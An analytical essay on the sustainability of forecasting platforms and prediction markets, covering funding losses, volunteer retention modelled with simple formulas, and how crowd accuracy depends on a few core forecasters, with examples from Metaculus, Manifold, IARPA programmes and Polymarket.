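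Metaculus and the University of Maryland had both received millions of dollars from the same funder, so its decision affected much of the field, not only the projects that lost money. AI forecasting may fare better than other kinds of forecasting because it is now part of a larger programme on AI. But it will have to compete for money with technical safety research and policy work, which used to have separate budgets.

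Short grants are especially a problem for questions that take years to resolve. A site funded by two-year grants has to win four renewals to keep a question open for ten years. If each renewal has an 80% chance, the chance of winning all four is about 41% (0.8⁴). The real chance is probably lower, because renewals from the same funder tend to fail together.

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small non-profit that made forecasting and estimation software, had money but also a funding problem. In 2026 its founder took a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, which left it with no full-time staff. According to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, QURI will formally close Foretold, a forecasting platform, and Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts on other sites, because neither has worked for some time. Two popular estimation tools will stay online because QURI has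 at least four years of committed funding for servers, updates and bookkeeping.

So QURI had enough money to keep software running, but no one to develop it. The founder also mentioned limited computing budgets and a belief that powerful AI might arrive soon. Fundraising had been difficult too, although QURI mostly asked for much less than $1 million, a year at a time. Two larger funders had been interested in this kind of work, first the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund. The founder said both "closed fairly quickly". FTX went bankrupt in 2022.

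The founder thought that money from Anthropic and similar sources might eventually improve the funding situation. That would be awkward for AI risk forecasting, because a platform's forecasts would be about the companies whose wealth funded it.

Even before the fund closed, a forecasting newsletter, *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (2025), complained that applicants could wait months for philanthropic grants and that grantmakers had not really published their strategy. Kalshi and Polymarket pay developers much faster, through weekly competitions, but they reward tools that serve their own platforms. The newsletter proposed giving promising public projects about $10,000 a year, within a week of asking. That would pay for a server, but not for anyone to write and settle questions.

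### Whether forecasting deserves the money

Much of the philanthropic money for forecasting came from effective altruists, who try to give where they think it will do the most good. In 2026 they argued in public about whether to stop funding it. A trader made the case for stopping. He had ranked first on Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, and he pointed out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

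He estimated, without giving a full breakdown, that effective altruists had spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and said there was little to show for it. Charities that distribute malaria nets can estimate how many lives they have saved, and animal campaigners can count the hens that no longer live in cages. He knew of no comparable case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. Early grants might have made sense as long shots, he argued, but a funder who backs long shots has to stop when they fail.

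He also argued that if forecasts were valuable, funders would hire teams of forecasters or subsidise markets on important questions. Instead they had mostly paid for platforms and tools. He suspected that the funding continued because forecasting is fun and had become part of effective altruist culture. Moving a market on some AI question from 57% to 53% feels like useful work, he wrote, even if nobody will act on the change.

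The reply came from the head of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which he founded with Philip Tetlock and others to study forecasting and run expert panels. He declared his interest. FRI's early support included $6,305,675 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*. He shared many of the trader's concerns and was uncertain whether forecasting research would have enough impact. But he said it had already informed some very important decisions, most of which he could not describe because the partners wanted confidentiality. FRI showed the evidence for this to its funders.

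He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and research groups that publish data, because their benefits are also widespread and hard to measure. He gave the economic effects of AI as an example. Economists strongly influence policy on this, and some AI researchers think they badly underestimate what is coming. Governments may spend billions on the problem. Recording both groups' forecasts now would cost a tiny fraction of that and would at least show later which group was more accurate.

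The trader answered that it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. Another participant noticed that the reply was almost entirely about AI, and concluded that funders should judge FRI's kind of forecasting against everything else they could fund in AI safety. The head of FRI broadly agreed. Coefficient Giving has set up roughly that comparison by moving its key grants to funds such as the one for transformative AI.

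I don't think the public evidence settles the dispute. The trader asked for proof that most think tanks couldn't supply either, and it would be strange to expect a three-year-old research institute to show that it had saved lives. But confidential success stories can't persuade people who haven't heard them, and those who have heard them have already paid. A researcher who runs a platform for predicting the results of social science studies knew of no randomised trial on whether forecasts improve decisions, but was working on one.

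Siegel has been selling forecasting platforms for twenty years. He founded Inkling in 2006 and Cultivate Labs in 2014, and he counted more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks as customers. He said that customers cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers did not use the forecasts, and that none had cancelled because the software was bad or the forecasts inaccurate. The two reasons are connected, since employees have little reason to keep forecasting when their managers ignore the results.

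He blamed office politics, because acting on an unwelcome forecast about a late product or a budget overrun may force a manager to admit a mistake or give up some control. He thought INFER's $8 million grant was less than it sounded, because selling to the US government requires introductions from former senior officials and months of contracting, which sometimes fails anyway. He wanted funders to spend less on accuracy and more on getting forecasts used, for example by studying arrangements in which managers agree beforehand how they will respond if a forecast passes a certain level.

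Siegel has an interest in blaming the customers, and customers who leave may give a polite reason instead of the real one. His account still fits the record of Foretell's successors and Google better than an explanation based on money alone. The end of a grant explains when a platform closes, but whether anyone provides another depends on whether somebody would miss the forecasts.

### Two teams that IARPA stopped paying

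IARPA is a useful test because it funded two academic teams and stopped paying for both projects in 2015. One team, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania, won IARPA's forecasting tournament. The other team, at George Mason University, entered the same tournament with a prediction market called DAGGRE. It used Robin Hanson's design for a combinatorial market, in which people can bet on how one event would change the chance of another.

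DAGGRE closed first, but its team got more money from the same agency, IARPA. Hanson reported in *Announcing* in January 2014 that the team had rebuilt the system for science and technology questions, with room for ten times as many users, and renamed it SciCast. Siegel's Inkling designed the interface. SciCast was the main project in a two-year IARPA programme due to end in June 2015.

SciCast came close to what IARPA had wanted. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* describes a plan for about 10,000 experts to forecast roughly 1,000 events a year. More than 10,000 people took part, and the site published over 700 questions. Independent testers found that its accuracy beat existing benchmarks by 40% in the best comparison. SciCast still suspended operations in June 2015. Its organisers expected to reopen that autumn with a large new sponsor, but they had not done so by January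 2016.

This is the best evidence for the sponsor explanation, because the site met most of its targets and closed when the programme ended. A research agency pays to find out whether a method works. Once it knows, it has no particular reason to keep the site open, so a good result can end the funding just as a bad one can.

Good Judgment faced the same deadline and survived. Its founders turned the project into a company that sells forecasts from its superforecasters and trains clients' staff. In 2015 it also opened Good Judgment Open, a public platform where anyone can forecast and the company can find new talent. It has also received philanthropic money for research and teaching, so it has never been wholly independent of sponsors, but it no longer depends on a single agency renewing its contract.

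The difference probably came from what each team had left to sell. SciCast had software and a crowd, and a market needs its crowd to keep trading between customers. The Good Judgment Project had a list of forecasters with proven accuracy, whom clients could hire for a few questions at a time. It also had the prestige of winning and, from September 2015, Tetlock's bestselling book *Superforecasting*. Two teams are too few to show how much each advantage mattered.

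Other communities that survived either found new support or needed very little. Volunteers supported the Foresight Exchange, corporate clients supported NewsFutures, and the Iowa market was cheap to run.

Sponsorship also seems to depend on very few people. Jason Matheny managed both of the IARPA programmes. He later founded CSET, which opened Foretell, and was RAND's chief executive when RAND took over INFER. He may not have made each of those decisions, but much of the institutional support for public forecasting in the United States followed his career. A community that needs ten years of support would be safer with sponsors who became interested in forecasting independently of one another.

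Good Judgment's reliance on paying clients has drawbacks for anyone interested in AI risk. The clients choose the questions and may keep the answers to themselves. A bank or ministry will pay for a forecast that helps it plan for next year, but it gains little from keeping a public question about AI open until 2036. It can also stop buying forecasts at any time.

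## How volunteer forecasters arrive, stay and leave

Most people who forecast on an open platform are unpaid, even if a sponsor pays for servers and staff. They join out of curiosity or for a contest, and can leave without telling anyone. If forecasting sites behave like other volunteer projects, such as Wikipedia, a site lasts only while enough newcomers become regulars to replace the regulars who leave. Good forecasts and a generous sponsor would then help a site last only if they attracted people or gave them a reason to stay.

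### From visitor to regular

Most forecasters start as readers who follow a link from a friend or a newspaper. Some open an account, make a forecast and come back later to change it, and a few go on to comment and write questions. People drop out at every step. Forecasting also gives slower feedback than most hobbies, because a new forecaster has to wait for the event, while a new Wikipedia editor sees the changed article at once. Questions in a 2019 IARPA competition lasted 87 days on average (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024, *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*), so a beginner could easily lose interest before getting a score.

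Arrivals and departures together determine how big a site can get. Suppose a site has A active users this month, keeps a share r of them next month and gains N newcomers. Next month it has rA + N. The number stops changing when A = rA + N, which gives

active users = monthly newcomers ÷ (1 − monthly retention)

The table applies this to an imaginary site with 200 newcomers a month.

| Monthly retention | Active users in the long run | Average stay | Time for a one-off intake to halve | Share of that intake left after a year |
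|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 5 months | 3.1 months | 7% |
| 90% | 2,000 | 10 months | 6.6 months | 28% |
| 95% | 4,000 | 20 months | 13.5 months | 54% |

Raising monthly retention from 90% to 95% increases the long-run number of forecasters as much as doubling the number of newcomers does, and the gain lasts without further publicity. A one-off intake doesn't change the long-run number. If 3,000 extra people join in one month and 90% stay each month, about 850 of them are left after a year and 240 after two.

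Real retention isn't constant, because newcomers usually leave much faster than people who have been around for a year. A big intake therefore shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly. The formula also counts someone who takes six months off as one departure and one arrival. It is still good enough to show how few forecasters would stay active through a ten-year question about AI. With 90% monthly retention, about three in a million of the original forecasters would still be active when the question resolved. With 98%, about 9% would be. Nearly everyone with a forecast on such a question at the end would have joined after it opened.

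### How Wikipedia stopped keeping its newcomers

Wikipedia is the best-studied case of a volunteer site that stopped growing. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that the English edition peaked at 56,400 active editors in March 2007, and examines why the number then fell.

To check whether the keenest people had joined early and later arrivals were worse, the researchers and some Wikipedia volunteers rated the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. The share who were at least trying to help fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, then held roughly steady. But between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of these well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reversed in their first session tripled, from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later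 fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover. If those who remained stayed as long as earlier ones had, that drop alone would eventually cut the number of long-term editors by more than half.

Well-meaning newcomers to Wikipedia had about 40% lower odds of staying if their first edits were reversed, after controlling for the year they joined and how much they edited. The odds seem to have been even lower when the editor who reversed them used a tool built for rapid rejection, though that estimate is imprecise. Users of Huggle, the fastest such tool, replied to only 7% of the newcomers who tried to discuss a reversal, while editors who worked by hand replied to more than half. These are correlations, and retention also fell over the years for reasons other than rejection. Newcomers who received a message from another editor were more likely to stay, but people who stay longer also have more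 time to receive one.

The main rival explanation was that Wikipedia was nearly finished. Halfaker and colleagues doubted this because fewer than 0.4% of its articles had a "good" rating. If the explanation were right, it would reassure forecasting sites, because there are always new questions to forecast. Rejection of newcomers' work is a bigger worry for these sites. They have less reason for it than Wikipedia does, though, because one poor forecast barely moves a median, while one false sentence spoils an article. The questions newcomers write are more like articles, and on Metaculus a moderator has to approve each one.

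The decline lasted, and by July 2025 the number of people editing English Wikipedia articles each month had fallen by 69% and the number of edits by 55%, according to Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*. The most active editors were doing a larger share of the editing. Other communities may not follow the same course. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) notes that most research on Wikipedia covers only the English edition, so its findings might not apply elsewhere.

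Losing volunteers on this scale would probably harm a forecasting site more than it harms Wikipedia, because a forecast goes out of date within weeks unless somebody updates it, while an article is still useful years after its author has left.

Wikipedia's attempts to keep newcomers have mostly disappointed. The largest trial, which covered 244,060 people on 27 non-English Wikipedias, gave some newcomers a home page that suggested easy first tasks. According to *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), these newcomers were slightly more likely to make a first edit, but they were no more likely to stay and did no more or better work. In an earlier study, personal welcome messages slowed newcomers' loss of interest, while generic invitations made it worse. A friendlier home page can prompt a first contribution, but getting people to do much more seems to require contact with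 another person.

### Metaculus and its contests

Metaculus began as an academic experiment. Aguirre and Laughlin, then both at the University of California, Santa Cruz, opened it with a former postdoc, Max Wainwright, in November 2015, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site. Science News' early report *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind* lists some of the first questions, such as whether 2016 would be the hottest year on record and whether people would find evidence of aliens soon. The founders wanted to know whether a crowd's guesses could be reliable, and thought the answers might help scientists choose what to work on.

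The Covid-19 pandemic gave the site a subject that people far outside this circle cared about, and disease forecasting continued there after the emergency. In 2024 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included crowd probabilities in its outlook for the respiratory disease season for the first time, and eight pro forecasters supplied detailed analysis. But a large membership doesn't guarantee a large crowd on any one topic. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) estimates that the whole community had about 15,000 forecasters around 2022. The tournament it analyses, on the course of an epidemic wave, drew 47 of them.

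From 2022, large grants from Open Philanthropy paid for a much more professional operation at Metaculus. In 2024 its staff rewrote the entire site and made the code public. Metaculus (2025) reported that by February 2025 a third of code contributors were outsiders and a dozen organisations had copied the code for their own use. The new site guided beginners through their first forecasts. Wikipedia's trial suggests that such tutorials may lead more people to make a first forecast without increasing the number who stay.

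Metaculus had the biggest intake in its history in early February 2025, when it opened its second contest with Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund that uses the contest to find recruits. By the next day, more than 17,000 people from over 100 countries had registered, over ten times as many as the year before and more than the site's estimated membership three years earlier. More than 3,000 people had entered the annual contest run with the blog Astral Codex Ten, twice the previous year's number. Thousands of Brazilians joined within days, drawn by a tournament in Portuguese. The staff acknowledged that the growth was causing problems and asked regular users to welcome the newcomers.

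Metaculus has not published how many of these people stayed. The number who took part is also uncertain, because some people who register for a contest may never forecast in it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) gives a final count of 2,975 for the blog's contest, slightly below the early figure.

If one in ten of the 17,000 became a regular and 90% of those regulars stayed each month, Metaculus would have gained 1,700 regulars in February 2025 and still had about 480 of them a year later. If one in fifty became a regular, about 100 would be left at the same monthly retention. Both numbers are far below 17,000, but either would be useful to a site whose smaller tournaments attract a few dozen people.

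The contests' design gives some reason to expect the lower end. Bridgewater entrants hope for a prize or a job, and their contest ends after two months. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) asked entrants to submit forecasts by 17 January, when a snapshot would determine the ranking and the division of $10,000 in prizes. Entrants could update their forecasts all year, but updates after the snapshot counted only for the site's own leaderboards, so someone who wanted only to win could finish in a weekend and never return.

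Prize money alone probably doesn't explain why strong forecasters come back. The top five in the 2025 Astral Codex Ten contest won only about $100 each. The winner, Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, usually finishes in the top twenty or so, which suggests that the annual contest has kept at least some of its best entrants for years. A contest regular who writes the blog Entropic Thoughts (2026) had stopped entering the Metaculus Cup, a series of seasonal tournaments, but returned for the spring 2026 edition, planning to spend less time on it. A monthly count of participants would show that blogger leaving and returning, but not the reduced effort.

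Metaculus still looks busy in 2026. From January to March it ran its third contest with Bridgewater, offering $30,000 (Metaculus, *Bridgewater Contest*, 2026). The autumn Metaculus Cup, which ends on 1 January 2027, has a $5,000 prize pool and new questions each week. Metaculus will add $2,500 if the crowd beats a guest forecaster, the Spanish journalist Kiko Llaneras (Metaculus, 2026). Weekly questions give volunteers a better reason to return than a single deadline in January. But the questions must resolve within the season, so the format that suits volunteers excludes most of what an AI risk forecaster would want to ask.

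### Manifold and the cash prizes

Manifold, which Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett started in December 2021, tried to remove the barriers that newcomers faced on other sites. Staff chose the questions on those sites, but on Manifold anyone could write a question, let other people bet play money on it and then rule on the outcome. In the launch post, James Grugett gave the example of asking whether your own date will go well. He accepted that question writers might cheat, but thought that trusting one person made everything simpler. Play money also let newcomers try the site without a bank card.

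Grugett wrote that nearly everyone he and his co-founders told about the idea thought it was crazy, including partners at Y Combinator, the startup investor. Scott Alexander did not, and he gave them a grant and sent his readers to the prototype. Grugett considered it a big part of Manifold's success that users could post questions without a moderator's approval. This helped bring in new users as well as questions. Chen wrote that Manifold grew mainly because users sent questions to their friends, who presumably cared more about a friend's date than about a stranger's election forecast. Personal questions also tend to settle quickly, so beginners soon find out whether they were right.

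Manifold kept its rules loose as it grew, while Wikipedia tightened its own, but Manifold's growth caused a different problem. Chen left in April 2024 and explained why in a post that users could bet on, *Will I regret leaving Manifold?* For about a year the team had prioritized raising the number of daily users or reaching the next round of investment. He found both goals uninspiring, and he was uneasy when the team's work got people addicted. He felt that the community had fewer people interested in how markets work and more random speculation, and that the site had become "a fun game to bet on the news". He also expected AI to do most forecasting before long. He went on to work on Manifund, a site for funding projects that benefit the public.

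In September 2024 Manifold began letting users bet a second currency, sweepcash, and exchange their winnings for real money. The plan relied on US sweepstakes law, which the company saw as a tested way around the CFTC's restrictions on election and sports markets. Manifold closed the scheme on 28 March 2025, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Manifold (prediction market)*.

Stephen Grugett, the chief executive, gave Manifold's investors two reasons that month for ending sweepcash. Regulators had relaxed, so Kalshi could offer the same bets legally and was better placed to do so. More importantly, fewer people had used sweepcash than the company expected. It had made the site more confusing, and users associated Manifold so strongly with play money that they found the change hard to accept. After the company announced the shutdown, he wrote, site use and the conversion of new visitors into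 users rose for the first time in months.

The chief executive had just dropped his main plan, so he had every reason to give investors good news about the next one, and he can only have had a few weeks of data. But he began by admitting failure, and the timing supports that part of his account. Sweepcash launched two months before a presidential election, when Kalshi and Polymarket were gaining users faster than ever. If Manifold had stayed small because it lacked cash prizes, adding them then should have attracted many more people. Those people may have gone to the bigger exchanges instead, where they could win more. Either way, cash had little effect on the users Manifold already had.

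Manifold was down to three people by then, and it stopped trying to appeal to everyone. Many of its active users worked at AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or at trading firms, and it decided to recruit more people like them. It also planned to earn money from a job board and sponsored tournaments, and to become the leading site for forecasting and discussing AI. Its dating site had become a separate business run by a former Manifold developer, and Manifold kept a tenth of it.

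The regulars who remained were keen. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes how they invented structured loans in play money and then went through a small version of the 2008 financial crash. The episode began when someone noticed that prices rarely get close to 100%, even for near-certain events. A site with a few hundred such users could outlast one with many thousands of sports bettors, at least as a place to discuss AI. It is less clear whether they will put the same energy into a dull question that settles in 2035.

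### Paid forecasters leave too

IARPA's tournaments show how far money can reduce this dropout. In the 2011–2015 tournament, which Good Judgment won, some forecasters took part in all four seasons and others in only one, according to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026). In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock's team attributed roughly 10% of its advantage to recruiting and retaining better forecasters.

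The organisers of IARPA's 2019 competition, which tested whether statistical models could help human forecasters, tried harder to keep people. They recruited 1,085 forecasters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For the 547 who used the new system, with its models and data, they chose people who had completed long studies before and removed those who wrote careless explanations. These forecasters earned $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts, and the most accurate could also win prizes.

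Benjamin and colleagues don't give a dropout rate, but the number of forecasts gives a rough estimate of attendance. Someone who attended every week from April to November would have made about 175 forecasts. The average was 134 for the group with the new system and 148 for a comparison group on another site, or 77% and 85% of full attendance. Real attendance was probably lower, because people could make extra forecasts without pay. It was still good for eight months of routine work, but a full season cost about $700 per person. At that rate, a thousand people would cost $700,000, or 140 times the prize pool of the current Metaculus Cup.

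Another paper on the same programme, *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020), counts 2,240 people who could forecast as much or as little as they liked. The organisers added new questions every week to keep them interested. These forecasters made 98,258 forecasts, about 44 each, a third of what the people with a weekly quota made. The two groups may overlap, and the difference could have other causes, but a paid quota seems to get more forecasts out of people than new questions do.

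People leave faster when the tasks are harder. *Individuals vs. BARD*, an experiment with software for working through evidence in teams, lost 10% of its participants each week and half of them over six rounds, although it paid them and gave them teammates. Its organisers were pleased, because studies that question a panel in repeated rounds often lose between 15% and 50% after the first round. A larger IARPA study, which compared several systems, had to stop early. The longer the training for a system took, the more people left before it ended. A site that uses long training to get careful forecasters can therefore expect to lose more volunteers, even if the training improves those who finish.

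Professional interest isn't enough either. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two Covid-19 forecasting tournaments held by public health practitioners in England. Seventeen people entered the first, nine of them returned for the second, and nobody new joined. The nine had scored about the same in the first tournament as the whole group, so poor results don't seem to have driven the others away. With no newcomers, the formula gives a long-run size of zero.

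### Whether the news explains the falls

Interest in forecasting rises and falls with events, so a drop in activity might just mean that the news is quieter. Fortune (2025) found that downloads of the Kalshi and Polymarket apps fell by well over 90% between October 2024 and June 2025. Trading on the two exchanges nevertheless reached record levels later.

A site can lose active users because fewer people arrive or because fewer stay. Downloads measure newcomers. If downloads fall by 90% and retention doesn't change, the number of active users will eventually fall by 90% too. So a fall after an election doesn't show that users have become dissatisfied. Kalshi recovered partly by adding sport, which gives people a new reason to come back every week. Seasonal contests cause similar swings at Metaculus. Its largest intakes come in January and February, so a lower count in August would be weak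 evidence of decline unless it was also lower than the previous August's.

But the news can't explain everything. Wikipedia's decline has continued since 2007, through several elections and a pandemic. Its retention of newcomers began to fall while the site was still famous and growing, even though their quality held steady. A lack of news also wasn't the problem when Manifold offered cash bets, since it did so during a presidential campaign.

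Public data can't show whether new Metaculus forecasters stay. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, an essay on the EA Forum, pointed out that Manifold published its monthly active users and Metaculus did not. Even monthly totals would mix old users with new ones. A better measure would be how many of the people who made their first forecast in a given month, such as February 2025, were still forecasting six and twelve months later. Comparing that group with people who joined in a quiet month would show whether contests and big news stories bring in people who keep forecasting.

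## How much depends on a few forecasters

Most newcomers soon leave a forecasting site, so the people who stay make most of the forecasts. A site with thousands of members can depend on a few dozen of them. Losing almost any one forecaster would matter little on a popular question, but a neglected question may have only two or three to begin with.

### Who makes the forecasts

PredictionBook published every forecast and who made it, which makes it the easiest site to check. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, a post on the EA Forum, counts 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 users. A third of the users made only one forecast, while 76 users (4%) made more than 100 each. Those 76 made 68% of all forecasts, and one of them made 9% of the total.

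Forecasts were similarly concentrated in the Metaculus epidemic tournament, which had 47 entrants. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* reports a median of three forecasts per person and a mean of about ten, so the busier half must have made at least 85% of the forecasts. Figures for comments are scarcer. RAND counted 36,567 comments in 2024, more than the number of forecasts that year, but did not publish how many people wrote them.

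Skill on prediction markets is also concentrated in a small minority of accounts. Four researchers at London Business School and Yale studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. *Wisdom of a Few?* (LeCompte, 2026) reports that they compared the direction of each account's trades with random trading to separate skill from luck. About 3% of accounts made profits that luck could not explain. One of the four, Gomez-Cram, writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that prices reached the right level mostly because of this minority's trades. The other accounts did most of the trading but did not make prices more accurate.

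That 3% is more than 50,000 accounts, though, so losing a few would hardly affect Polymarket. In the epidemic tournament, 3% would be one person. The skilled group may also be less stable than it sounds. Only 44% of its members still looked skilled on data the researchers hadn't used to pick them, so some had probably been lucky.

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of the profits. This is weaker evidence of skill, because that 1% includes anyone who got lucky on one enormous bet. A few rich accounts can also dominate a market without knowing more than anyone else. In the markets on one Dota 2 video game tournament, 1% of accounts supplied 72.8% of the money, according to Finance Magnates' *Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading the Odds*.

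### Ten forecasters or a hundred

A forecasting platform's aggregate counts each person once per question. Someone who has made 4,301 forecasts across the site therefore has no more influence on a given question than a beginner, unless the site gives extra weight to forecasters with good track records.

The value of each extra person depends on how much people's mistakes overlap. Suppose each forecaster's error, the gap between their probability and the best one available at the time, averages zero and has variance σ². Suppose also that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n forecasts then has an expected squared error of

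(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The part divided by n shrinks as the crowd grows, but ρ does not. If ρ is 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.55σ² for 10 people and 0.505σ² for 100, so losing 90 of the 100 raises it by only about 9%. Ten people with a correlation of 0.4 would have an error of 0.46σ², which is lower than the 0.5σ² that an unlimited crowd would approach at a correlation of 0.5.

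Metaculus data roughly follow this pattern. One analysis followed 163 questions as the number of forecasters on each grew from 2 to 32. It left out questions on which the crowd was already nearly certain.

| Forecasters | Error in the formula at ρ = 0.5 | Crowd's average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75σ² | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.625σ² | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.563σ² | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.531σ² | 0.193 |
| 32 | 0.516σ² | 0.179 |

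The two columns use different scales, because a Brier score also includes the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. In both, most of the improvement comes by the eighth forecaster. The Metaculus scores probably exaggerate the benefit of a crowd, since the later forecasters also had more recent news. Across a larger set of 626 questions, each doubling of the crowd was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower, but the margin of error included no improvement.

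A Metaculus employee found that no select group of top forecasters clearly beat the whole crowd. The test covered more than 1,000 questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For every question, the employee picked the 5 to 30 people with the best records before it opened, and compared their combined forecast with everyone else's. The best five did worse than the rest. The best thirty did better than the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters and worse on more popular ones. Removing the worst forecasters made the whole crowd slightly less accurate.

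*Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction* recomputed the crowd's forecast without each user in turn. More than 90% of individual contributions changed the Brier score by less than 2%. The average contribution improved the aggregate, but the average user made it slightly worse. Both can be true only if people who forecast often help more than people who forecast once or twice, so the core does matter to accuracy, though each contribution usually has a small effect.

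RAND's results look more favourable to an elite. RAND chose 50 pro forecasters from its top performers, and they beat the crowd throughout the 2024 season. But RAND assigned them topics each month and invited them to meetings with subject experts, while the best forecasters on Metaculus forecast whatever they liked and could let old forecasts go stale. Part of the pros' lead may therefore come from the extra attention. To find out how much, RAND would have needed to give 50 ordinary forecasters the same assignments.

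### When a few traders set the price

A small group has far more power in a market, because people who are more confident can stake more. Forsythe and colleagues used this idea in 1992 to explain why the Iowa market was accurate even though its traders were a narrow group with ordinary biases. Under their marginal-trader hypothesis, a few active, unbiased traders set the price by betting against everyone else's mistakes.

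Suppose 95 supporters of a candidate will pay 70 cents for a contract that is worth 50, and each stakes $20. Five careful traders can hold the price near 50 cents by staking $380 each to match the supporters' $1,900. If the supporters stake $100 each, the five need $1,900 each, which Iowa's $500 limit would not allow, so the price would stay too high. If the same hundred people instead gave forecasts that were combined by taking the median, the five would hardly move it, whether or not the other 95 were wrong.

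*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) tested the hypothesis with Kalshi's records from the 2024 election. About 86% of the traders were men and half were under 30. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to the politics of their home area. Kalshi's prices on the national race had a better average Brier score (0.185) than three leading poll-based models, which scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

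The accuracy comparison is weaker evidence than the trading records. The daily scores span a month, but they all depend on the outcome of one race, and because Donald Trump won, whoever had rated his chances highest scored best. The capped market, PredictIt, scored 0.219, which fits the idea that limits keep careful traders from correcting the price.

The results for the House of Representatives are more relevant to AI risk. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the vote, and they drew $236,000, or about $10,000 each. FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 on these districts, where lower is better. Kalshi scored 0.241, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. Six days is a short test, but skilled traders have little reason to trade in a market with so little money. Many AI questions would have the same problem.

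Casual traders help indirectly, because skilled traders take part to profit from their losses. Every other year, the Queen's Club tennis tournament in London overlaps with a major football tournament, which draws bettors away. On the Betfair exchange from 2008 to 2013, prices for the tennis were less accurate in the years when the two overlapped. So a market can depend on a skilled minority for its accuracy and also need casual traders.

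### What a departing core takes with it

When a site loses its core forecasters, the first effect is fewer forecasts on each question. PredictionBook had 14,033 questions, averaging 3.4 forecasts each. Without its 76 busiest users, the average would have been 1.1. Some of those questions were personal ones that nobody else would have missed, but a site with many questions can quickly fall below the eight or ten forecasters at which the gains from averaging level off. According to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), people had submitted more than 10,000 questions to Metaculus by 2025 and made over 2 million forecasts. That is about 200 per question, but the total includes repeat forecasts by the same people, and popular questions receive a disproportionate number.

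Updates are even more concentrated than first forecasts. On PredictionBook, one person made 34% of them and three people made 51%. This matters most on questions that stay open for years. Metaculus's weighting lets about ten active people move the combined forecast of a hundred, so a small core can keep a long question current. If those ten leave, the combined forecast can stay unchanged through a year of news, until the old forecasts expire. Ten excellent forecasters who meet for an afternoon may be more accurate than a crowd of 200 that day, but less accurate over two years if only the crowd keeps updating.

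Comments carry information that a probability doesn't. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) found that a model combining forecasts could make use of people's written reasons. In a sample of 400 justifications, those behind wrong forecasts mentioned earlier forecasts about twice as often as those behind correct ones (31.5% against 16%). People who explain what they found are harder to replace than people who repeat what the crowd already thinks. These regulars often write questions too, and without new questions the other members have nothing new to forecast.

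A core that stays for years can also be a problem if its members share a bias. The formula assumes that errors average zero. If everyone overestimates a chance by 10 percentage points, that adds 0.01 to the squared error, however large the crowd. The EA Forum analysis found that forecasters on both PredictionBook and Metaculus overestimated how often things would happen, and the bias seemed to grow with the time until resolution. That would distort forecasts about AI in the 2030s more than forecasts about next month.

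*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and points out that a bias can last if few informed traders bet against it. If a site's core forecasters mostly work at AI companies or admire them, they may likewise be too slow to doubt the deadlines those companies publicly set for themselves.

### Spreading the work, and what it costs

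The easiest remedy is to move effort from crowded questions to neglected ones. Suppose a site's members make 2,000 forecasts a month, with no one forecasting the same question twice. With 20 questions, each gets 100 forecasts and has an error of 0.505σ² at ρ = 0.5. With 200 questions, each gets ten, and the error is only 0.55σ². With 1,000 questions, it rises to 0.75σ². A site could therefore cover ten times as many questions with little loss of accuracy, as long as it kept about ten people on each. But volunteers choose popular questions partly because they are more interesting, and scoring systems often reward that choice.

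In a prediction market, the site itself can trade when few others do. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared an ordinary exchange, where traders deal only with one another, with a market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule, a formula that sets a price at which traders can always buy or sell. The market using the formula produced more accurate forecasts, especially on questions with little activity. The site has to cover any losses, which on a yes/no question can reach b × ln 2, where b sets how much money it takes to move the price. If b is $1,000, the maximum loss is $693. Using play money would remove this cost, but traders would have less reason to want to win it.

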